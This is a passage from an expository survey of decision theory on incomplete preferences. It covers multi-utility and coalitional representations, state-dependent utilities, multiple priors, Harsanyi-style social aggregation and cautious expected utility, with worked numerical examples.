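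On sets that are not convex, maximizing functions in U is a stricter standard than comparing options in pairs. It excludes the earlier option (0.4, 0.4), for example, although neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) beats it. In games, this method finds the pure-strategy equilibria in which no mixed strategy would be better for any player, given what the others do.

#### Two relations instead of one

In 2012 Galaabaatar and Karni obtained the same representation of strict preference for finitely many prizes, assuming a best and a worst lottery. As Evren explains, they take strict preference as given and define p as weakly preferred to q if every lottery strictly better than p is also strictly better than q. This holds exactly when every function in U gives p at least the expected utility of q. Weak preference is therefore closed and has an ordinary multi-representation, while strict preference is open.

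A weak preference in only one direction no longer implies a strict preference. A 0.7 chance of g is weakly preferred to m but not vice versa, yet the gamble is not strictly preferred to m. Evren points out that one must then decide which relation guides choice. Using strict preference gives the same choices as Evren's theory, and using weak preference gives the same choices as the theory of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok.

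The definition also works only if there is a best lottery. If nothing is strictly better than p or q, each is weakly preferred to the other because there is no counterexample, however differently the functions rank them. Evren fixes this by requiring the condition to hold for every mixture of p and q with a common third lottery, and extends the result to infinitely many prizes.

### Why open and closed conditions conflict

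McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, prove that an incomplete preference with a strict part cannot satisfy both mixture continuity and the open condition. Their open condition requires that if x ≻ y, then for any z, mixing a small enough share of z into x leaves an option that is still better than y. In terms of the cone, a strict gain remains a strict gain after a small enough change in any direction.

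Strict dominance on the plane shows where the conflict arises. The change (1, 1) is a strict gain, (1, −1) is not a gain, and the straight line from the first to the second passes through (1, 0). Every change before that point is a strict gain, so mixture continuity would put (1, 0) in the cone. But (1, −ε) is outside the cone for every ε > 0, so the open condition prevents (1, 0) from being a strict gain. Both conditions can hold only if (1, 0) is an indifferent change. By the same reasoning, (0, 1) would be indifferent, and so would their sum (1, 1). But (1, 1) is a strict gain, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The committee's rule satisfies the open condition by leaving (1, 0) out of the cone, and ordinary dominance satisfies mixture continuity by including it.

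The general proof follows the same path. Let p be a strict gain and w any vector outside C, and suppose both conditions hold. On the segment from p to w, let e be the last point in C, which exists by mixture continuity. By the open condition, e is not p, and it is not a strict gain, since otherwise we could move further towards w without leaving C. So −e is in C. Writing e = (1−s)p + sw, with s strictly between 0 and 1, gives

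−w = ((1−s)p − e)/s,

which is in C because p and −e are. Hence, for every w, either w or −w is in C, and the preference is complete.

The argument requires at least one strict preference. A person who ranks no two different options satisfies both conditions. The standard Archimedean axiom is weaker than McCarthy and Mikkola's open condition. Together with mixture continuity, it allows the separate, internally complete groups of options described earlier.

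The conflict arises even without independence, as shown by a theorem that Schmeidler proved in 1971 and that does not involve mixtures. *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) builds on this theorem. The theorem implies that, on a connected space, a preorder with at least one strict preference must be complete if its weak upper and lower sets are closed and its strict upper and lower sets are open.

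McCarthy and Mikkola consider both conditions plausible because each excludes infinitesimal differences in value, and they mention that one could use the result as a new argument for completeness. The committee example gives a reason to doubt that argument. The members agree about some changes and disagree about others, so there must be a boundary between the two. A change on the boundary is good for one member and neutral for the other, and excluding infinitesimal differences does not require the committee to be indifferent to it.

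### Groups of utility functions without transitivity

Suppose that three people vote on lotteries over the prizes a, b and c, with these utilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Member 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Let p ≽ q if at least two members give p at least as much expected utility as q. Then a ≻ b, because members 1 and 3 prefer a to b. Likewise b ≻ c and c ≻ a, so the strict preferences form a cycle. Strong independence still holds, because mixing both lotteries with a third does not change the sign of any member's difference in expected utility.

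We can also describe the rule by saying that any two members can block a change. So p ≽ q exactly when each of the sets {u₁, u₂}, {u₁, u₃} and {u₂, u₃} contains a function that gives p at least as much expected utility as q. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, prove that a representation of this form exists for any reflexive relation that satisfies independence. It uses a collection of sets of utility functions, which they call coalitions, and

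p ≽ q if and only if every set U in the collection contains some u with E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u].

For Borel lotteries over a separable metric space, all the utility functions can be continuous and bounded, even if the preference relation is neither transitive nor continuous. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti proves the corresponding theorem for simple lotteries over any set of prizes. For these lotteries, each utility function can be zero for all but finitely many prizes.

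The version for simple lotteries has a short proof. For each change v outside C, let U_v be the set of all utility functions that make v a loss. Then U_v blocks v. To show that it blocks no change w in C, we need a function in U_v that does not make w a loss. If w = 0, any function in U_v will do. If w is a negative multiple of v, every function in U_v makes w a gain. Otherwise v and w are linearly independent, because w cannot be a positive multiple of v, and we can choose a function's values at v and w separately. Since v and w involve only finitely many prizes, the function can be zero at all other prizes.

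The theorem is general, but its coalitions need not correspond to anything in the person's thinking, because the proof assigns one blocking coalition to each change that the person does not accept. Leonetti's uniqueness result is correspondingly weak. Two collections represent the same relation exactly when they block the same changes. For instance, adding {u₁, u₂, u₃} to the majority example has no effect, because whenever all three members object, a coalition of two already blocks the change.

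#### What the other axioms add

The coalitions become more informative when the relation has more structure. For continuous relations over a compact space of prizes, Hara and colleagues obtain the following:

| If the relation is also | The collection can have |
|---|---|
| complete | sets that overlap in pairs |
| complete, with no strict cycles | a function common to all the sets |
| complete, with transitive strict preferences | only one set |
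| transitive | one function in each set |
| complete and transitive | one set with one function |

The fourth case is the multi-representation of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, and the last is the classical theorem. Overlapping sets imply completeness because if p and q were unranked, every function in one set would give p a strictly higher value than q, and every function in another would give q a strictly higher value than p. A function in both sets would have to do both, which is impossible.

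When there is only one set, p is at least as good as q if any function in the set gives p at least as high a value as q. With the two functions for the three prizes, m is indifferent to both the 0.5 and the 0.55 gamble, although the 0.55 gamble is strictly better than the 0.5 gamble. Indifference is therefore not transitive. This relation has the same strict preferences as Evren's, but it treats every pair that Evren's leaves unranked as indifferent.

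#### Choice with and without cycles

In the majority example, a draw that gives each prize probability ⅓ has an expected utility of about 0.47 for every member, so it beats each of the three prizes by two votes to one. But moving the probability of c to b produces a lottery that beats the draw, because b ≻ c. Any lottery can be improved in the same way, since it gives positive probability to some prize and, by independence, moving that probability to the prize that beats it is an improvement. The group therefore has no undominated lottery, and hence no best one.

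Suppose instead that member 1 has a veto, so that only {u₁, u₂} and {u₁, u₃} can block a change. We still have a ≻ b and b ≻ c, but the group is indifferent between a and c, since member 1 prefers a and the other two prefer c. Strict preference is therefore not transitive, but it has no cycles. The prize a is at least as good as every lottery, because it maximizes u₁, which belongs to both sets.

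The same argument works whenever all the sets have a function in common. Hara and colleagues use it to show that, when a relation is complete and continuous and has no strict cycles, every nonempty closed set of lotteries over a compact prize space has a best member, and Nash's theorem on the existence of mixed-strategy equilibria still holds. Choice is then almost as easy as with a single utility function, although maximizing the common function may miss some of the best options.

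One also cannot safely infer such preferences from selling prices, even when the preferences have no strict cycles. Someone may strictly prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely large one, yet be willing to sell the first gamble for less than the second. Experimenters have observed this pattern, known as preference reversal, since 1968.

Diversification can also leave an investor worse off. Hara and colleagues consider investors whose preferences are continuous, independent and consistent with second-order stochastic dominance, the ranking on which all risk-averse people with increasing utilities agree. If such an investor is indifferent between two assets, any portfolio of the two is at least as good as either. But if the investor is indifferent between each pair of three assets, some portfolio of the three can be strictly worse than one of them.

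## Reading the family: several tastes, several beliefs, several people

The representation theorems produce a family of functions but do not determine what the functions stand for. In the three-prize example, 0.3 and 0.7 may be values that one undecided person might give to m, or the values that two people give it. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* mentions both readings, and describes the undecided person as unsure about future tastes or attitudes to risk. If m is a ticket that yields g when it rains and b otherwise, 0.3 and 0.7 may instead be probabilities of rain.

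All three readings give the same ranking of lotteries over b, m and g. To tell them apart, we need options that specify what happens in each state of the world, and axioms that relate preferences in different states.

### Acts and state-dependent utilities

Acts, which Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963, are options of this kind. An act f assigns a lottery f(s) to each state s. Suppose there are finitely many states, such as rain and dry, and finitely many prizes.

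Every mixture-preserving function U on acts is a sum with one term for each state. To see this, let there be n states and fix some act h. For each state s, let f_s be the act that agrees with f in state s and with h in all other states. If we mix the n acts f_s in equal shares, each state gets its lottery from f with weight 1/n and its lottery from h with weight (n−1)/n. This is the same as mixing f and h with those weights, so

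U(f) + (n−1)U(h) = the sum of U(f_s) over all states s.

Each U(f_s) depends only on the lottery f(s) and preserves mixtures, so it is an expected utility. Absorbing the constant into the utilities gives

U(f) = the sum of f(s)(c) × v(s, c) over all states s and prizes c,

where f(s)(c) is the probability of prize c in state s. The number v(s, c) measures how much it matters to receive c in state s. By the finite-dimensional theorem, strong independence and mixture continuity guarantee a family of such functions.

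So far there are no probabilities of states. They appear if v(s, c) = p(s)u(c) for some probability distribution p on the states and some utility function u on the prizes, in which case v is a probability/utility pair. Suppose g is the best prize in every state and b the worst, and scale v so that v(s, b) = 0 for every s and the values v(s, g) add up to 1. Then p(s) has to be v(s, g), and the split works only if v(s, m)/v(s, g) is the same in every state with positive probability. For example, let

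v(rain, g) = v(dry, g) = 0.5, v(rain, m) = 0.29 and v(dry, m) = 0.21.

Here m is worth 0.58 when it rains and 0.42 when it is dry, so v is not a pair.

For complete preferences, one more axiom, state-independence, rules this out. It requires that if replacing lottery y with lottery x is acceptable in one state with positive probability, it is acceptable in every other state. Someone who is indifferent, when it rains, between m and a gamble with chance r of g must then also be indifferent between them when it is dry. So m is worth r in both states, and v splits into a probability and a utility.

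### Several beliefs

Truman Bewley's model, published in 2002, has one utility function and many probabilities. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) defines the model as ranking one act at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in a given set.

Suppose someone thinks that the probability of rain could be 0.3 or 0.7. Let R pay g if it rains and b if it is dry, and let D do the reverse. With u(b) = 0 and u(g) = 1, the expected utilities are:

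| | Rain has probability 0.3 | Rain has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Even gamble on g and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g if it rains, a 0.6 chance of g if it is dry | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The person does not rank R against D, or either of them against the even gamble. The last act is strictly better than all the others because it beats them under both probabilities. The even gamble is the mixture R½D, because a coin toss between the two bets gives a ½ chance of g whatever the weather.

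If the person were instead sure that the probability of rain is ½, but unsure whether m is worth 0.3 or 0.7, they would be indifferent among R, D and the even gamble and would not rank m against that gamble. So bets that pay only b or g reveal gaps in beliefs, and lotteries with known odds reveal gaps in tastes. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call these gaps indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. They give axioms for the model with one probability and many utilities. They also show that, under independence and continuity, a partial completeness property jointly characterises this model and the one with many probabilities and one utility.

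In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl report some experimental evidence that people have such gaps, of the kind Bewley's model describes. They designed choices in which certain patterns fit that model but contradict models that assume completeness.

#### Whether the probabilities are really beliefs

Preferences over acts cannot show that the numbers 0.3 and 0.7 are beliefs. Suppose someone is certain that the probability of rain is ½ but unsure how much a prize will matter to them in each kind of weather. Perhaps g is worth 0.6 if it rains and 1.4 if it is dry, or the other way round. Multiplying by ½ gives 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.7 and 0.3, which are exactly the numbers in the table for someone unsure about the weather. Robert Nau makes the general point in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that a person's true utilities could have a different scale in each state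 even when state-independence holds, and that these scales would affect preferences exactly as beliefs do.

The usual assumption is that the best and worst prizes each have the same utility in every state. This is reasonable for small sums of money and bets on the weather, but less so for a bet on whether one will fall seriously ill.

#### Requiring the support of only one probability

A person could also accept R in place of another act if at least one of the probabilities supports the exchange. Nakamura and Yanagita, following Lehrer and Teper, call such preferences justifiable. These preferences are complete but not transitive, like the relations with a single coalition in the previous section.

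Nakamura and Yanagita study a more general rule that resembles the coalitions of Hara and colleagues but uses sets of probabilities instead of sets of utilities. The rule accepts an exchange if all the probabilities in at least one set support it. The dual rule accepts an exchange if every set contains at least one probability that supports it. They prove that a preference of the general kind is complete if and only if, for some collection of sets, it accepts whatever either rule accepts. If it accepts only what both rules accept, it satisfies a weak form of transitivity: whenever x ≽ f ≽ y and x and y do not depend on the state, x ≽ y.

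### Several beliefs and several tastes

When both beliefs and tastes vary, it matters which probabilities go with which utilities. Suppose one function sets both the probability of rain and the value of m at 0.3, and another sets both at 0.7. Consider an act that gives m if it is dry and b if it rains. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under the first function and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the second, so it is as good as a 0.21 chance of g. If we allow all four combinations, its expected utility ranges from 0.09 to 0.49, and the person does not rank it against the 0.21 chance.

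*Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) pairs every utility with every probability, so r utilities and s probabilities give rs functions. According to Nau, this model lacks a compelling axiomatic basis but arises naturally when an analyst asks about beliefs and values separately. The more general model allows any set of probability-utility pairs. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gives two sets of axioms for a representation with many probabilities and many utilities. The 2019 paper reports that the axioms then known for models with a single probability or a single utility covered any compact metric space of prizes, while those for models with many of both required a finite set.

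#### No compromise between two pairs

For lotteries with known odds, any average of two utility functions also respects the preferences they share. This is not true of probability/utility pairs. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) start from a theorem they proved in 1989. The theorem is that if two people have different probabilities and different utilities, but agree on the ranking of at least two prizes, the only probability/utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two.

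The two pairs above show why. Any function that respects the shared preferences is, after rescaling, an average of the two with weights λ and 1 − λ. In state s, the value of m is then a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.7, with weights proportional to λp₁(s) and (1−λ)p₂(s). The first person considers dry weather more likely than the second does, so their value of 0.3 gets more weight when it is dry. With λ = ½, m is worth 0.58 when it rains and 0.42 when it is dry, as in the earlier example. The value of m is the same in both states only if λ is 0 or 1.

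So a couple who want a joint preference of the usual kind, and want it to respect everything they agree on, have to adopt all of one partner's beliefs and values. They can avoid this by leaving options unranked where they disagree, or by accepting a joint preference under which the value of m depends on the weather. The theorem also complicates the mathematics, because the set of pairs that respect an incomplete preference need not be convex, so separating hyperplanes may produce functions that don't correspond to any pair. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extend the preference step by step, using transfinite induction.

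#### When state-independence is too weak

State-independence applies to comparisons between lotteries that do not depend on the state. An incomplete preference may contain few such comparisons, so the axiom constrains it less. Nau proves that, for finitely many states and prizes, the axiom guarantees that at least one pair respects the preference. Pairs may still not be enough to represent it.

Nau's counterexample has three states, each with a probability of at least 0.1. An act X gives b in state 1, m in state 2 and g in state 3, and the person considers it at least as good as an even gamble on g and b. They also say that the advantage of X over the even gamble is large enough to make up for either of these losses:

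- receiving m instead of a 0.9 chance of g in state 1;
- receiving a 0.1 chance of g instead of m in state 2.

Under any pair, m has a single value, which must be below 0.9, above 0.1, or both. At least one of the exchanges is therefore a loss, so X must be strictly better than the even gamble. Nau calculates that X is worth at least 0.564 under every pair consistent with these statements. The minimum occurs when the states have probabilities 0.41, 0.1 and 0.49 and m is worth 0.743.

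With the same probabilities, a state-dependent function can make m worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. Neither exchange is then a loss, and X is worth only 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. The usual axioms allow this function, so the person can leave X unranked against a 0.54 chance of g, even though every pair that is consistent with their statements ranks X higher.

Nau closes this gap with a stronger axiom. Suppose a change d is acceptable both on its own and when we also replace y by x in event E. If E has probability at least p > 0 and F has probability at most q, then d must remain acceptable when we instead make p/q of the same replacement in F. Every pair satisfies this condition. If replacing y by x lowers utility by k, then doing so in E lowers expected utility by at least pk, while making p/q of the replacement in F lowers it by at most pk. Nau proves that the condition, together with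 the other axioms, is also sufficient for a set of pairs to represent the preference. In the example, applying the condition once raises the lower limit for X from 0.5 to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly raises the limit to 0.564.

Seidenfeld proposed instead that if ranking the 0.54 gamble above X would contradict the axioms, the person must rank X above the gamble. This follows if preferences are complete, because one of the two rankings has to hold, but it is a substantial extra assumption if they are incomplete, because the person may leave the two options unranked. Nau, who also discusses this proposal, adds that someone may choose the gamble over X without preferring it.

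If we start from strict preferences, there may be no probability-utility pair that fits them. Seidenfeld and colleagues take the strict preferences shared by two people. One gives the first of two states probability 0.1 and the middle prize utility 0.1, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If we add that the middle prize is strictly better than a 0.1 chance of the best prize and strictly worse than a 0.4 chance, we exclude both people's pairs, and by the 1989 theorem there are no others. Some of the remaining functions are still as close to a pair as we like. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that such "almost state-independent" utilities always exist, given a further axiom for states that may have probability 0.

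The same difficulty appears in a quantum version of the theory. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, replaces lotteries with quantum measurement effects and represents preferences by pairs of a probability and a density operator, which describes a quantum state. State-independence of the preference is too weak here, so Duarte imposes a stronger condition on each function in the family.

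### Several people

A family with one utility function per person represents unanimous preference, as in Pareto dominance. But individuals can also be undecided, and the group may want to rank options on which its members disagree.

Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if every individual and society have complete preferences that satisfy expected utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended this result to incomplete preferences in 2015. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) describes the extension as follows. Let each person i have a set Uᵢ of utility functions, and suppose society ranks x at least as high as y whenever everyone does. Then each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of functions, one from each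 Uᵢ, plus a constant.

This follows from the earlier uniqueness theorem when the sets are compact and convex and every function is 0 at b and 1 at g. The union of the sets Uᵢ represents the unanimous preference. Society's functions must be increasing for that preference, so they lie in the closed cone generated by the union and the constants. Under these assumptions, the cone contains exactly the weighted sums. Danan and colleagues show that if society must respect only unanimous indifference, some weights can be negative, so society may prefer the opposite of what everyone prefers.

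#### Respecting reserved judgment

Harsanyi's condition still allows society to ignore its members' doubts. Suppose two people both think m could be worth anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Society may use only the value 0.3 and so rank a 0.4 chance of g above m, although neither person ranks them that way.

Kurata and Nakamura add a principle they call Pareto*, under which society must not rank x at least as high as y if nobody does. It covers cases where some people consider policy A better than policy B and the rest cannot compare the two. Nobody considers B at least as good as A, so society must not either.

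Their theorem assumes that there are two outcomes that every function in every person's set ranks strictly in the same order. Pareto* then holds if and only if, whenever one function is chosen from each person's set, society's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions, plus a constant. If everyone's set contains the same function, society's set must also contain it, up to a positive affine transformation. In the example, society must therefore allow every value of m from 0.3 to 0.7, and Harsanyi's condition excludes all other values.

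Under Pareto*, society can sometimes rank options that one of its members leaves unranked. If one person's values for m run from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 0.7, society can use the single value 0.5, which lies between any value from the first set and any value from the second. Society then ranks m above a 0.4 chance of g. The second person agrees, while the first leaves the two unranked. But when everyone leaves two options unranked, society must too. Someone may reject the principle for that reason, for example if they think a government should settle questions its citizens cannot.

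#### Adding values that are not numbers

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends Harsanyi's theorem to all preorders that satisfy strong independence. It represents individual and social values as vectors, some of which may not be comparable. One example is a person who cares about fame, love and money. A unit of fame is worth (⅔, ⅓) and a unit of love (⅓, ⅔), and one bundle is better than another if it is at least as good in both coordinates and better in one. Money matters only as a tiebreaker. This person does not rank a unit of fame against a unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one of the other.

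The theorem assumes that society respects unanimous indifference and unanimous weak preference, and that it strictly prefers one option to another if at least one person does and nobody disagrees. It also assumes, roughly, that if one person leaves two options unranked and everyone else is indifferent between them, society leaves them unranked. McCarthy and colleagues prove that we can then choose the individual representations so that society's value is their sum. For infinite populations, they replace the sum with a linear map that agrees with it when only finitely many terms are nonzero.

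These conditions can hold even when Pareto* fails. Suppose two people have the preferences just described, and one exchanges a unit of fame for a unit of love while the other does the reverse. The changes are (−⅓, ⅓) and (⅓, −⅓). Neither person ranks exchanging against not exchanging, but the changes sum to zero, so a society that adds the vectors is indifferent. Pareto* would require society to leave the exchange unranked. To do that, society would also have to add each person's first coordinate to the other's second, which gives −⅔ and ⅔.

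The better answer depends on why the individuals are undecided. If both are unsure about the same question, how much fame is worth compared with love, one gains what the other loses whatever the answer is, so indifference makes sense. If each is unsure only about their own good, there is no reason to match their coordinates, and both might gain or both might lose.

Disagreement about probabilities creates a separate problem. Suppose one person thinks the probability of rain is 0.7 and another thinks it is 0.3. If they agree that the second will pay the first $10 if it rains and receive $10 from the first if it is dry, both expect to gain. Both prefer the bet, but only because at least one of them is wrong about the weather. Such spurious unanimity is a reason for society not to respect every shared preference over acts. Kurata and Nakamura report that Danan and three co-authors weakened the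 Pareto principle for this reason in 2016, and found that each of society's probabilities is then a weighted average of individual ones.

### Cautious choice

A person can also use a family of utilities to form a complete preference. In the cautious expected utility model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the person calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure sum with the same utility as the lottery, under each function. Being cautious, they then rank each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent. If every function gives one lottery at least as much utility as another, the person ranks it at least as high.

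This explains the common ratio effect. Suppose the family consists of a risk-neutral function and a function that rises in straight lines from 0 at $0 to 0.2 at $1,000, 0.9 at $3,000 and 1 at $4,000. The certainty equivalents of Allais's gambles are:

| Gamble | Risk-neutral | Other function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| B: a 0.8 chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | $2,714 | $2,714 |
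| C: a 0.25 chance of $3,000 | $750 | $1,071 | $750 |
| D: a 0.2 chance of $4,000 | $800 | $1,000 | $800 |

The person prefers A to B and D to C, although each function satisfies independence. A sure sum has the same certainty equivalent under every function, so caution never lowers its value. The model does not allow the reverse pattern. If the person strictly prefers B to A, B's certainty equivalent exceeds $3,000 under every function, so every function ranks D above C.

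Cautious preferences are convex, meaning that if x ≽ y, then any mixture of x and y is at least as good as y. This is because if both lotteries are worth at least $k under every function, so is any mixture of them. The same holds for someone who evaluates acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 model. In the rain example, R and D are both worth 0.3 to this person, and a coin toss between them is worth 0.5.

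Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, show how to test whether a list of weak and strict comparisons is consistent with some complete and convex preference. The test starts from any finite set of options. Under a convex preference, every mixture of these options is at least as good as the worst of them, and so is anything the person weakly prefers to such a mixture. We add all of these to the set, mix again, and repeat. The list passes for the original set if at least one of its options is not strictly preferred to anything in the enlarged set. For example, a list that ranks both x and y strictly above x½y fails for the set {x, y}.

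Quah and Tang prove that a list is consistent with a convex preference exactly when it passes the test for every finite set. Only sets of options that the person strictly prefers to something need checking. If there are k such options, there are up to 2ᵏ sets to check, but an algorithm needs at most k checks. The test remains practical if the preference must also respect stochastic dominance, or any other order that satisfies independence.

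A person who fails the test cannot be using any family of utilities in the cautious way. Passing is weaker evidence, since convex preferences can also arise for other reasons.
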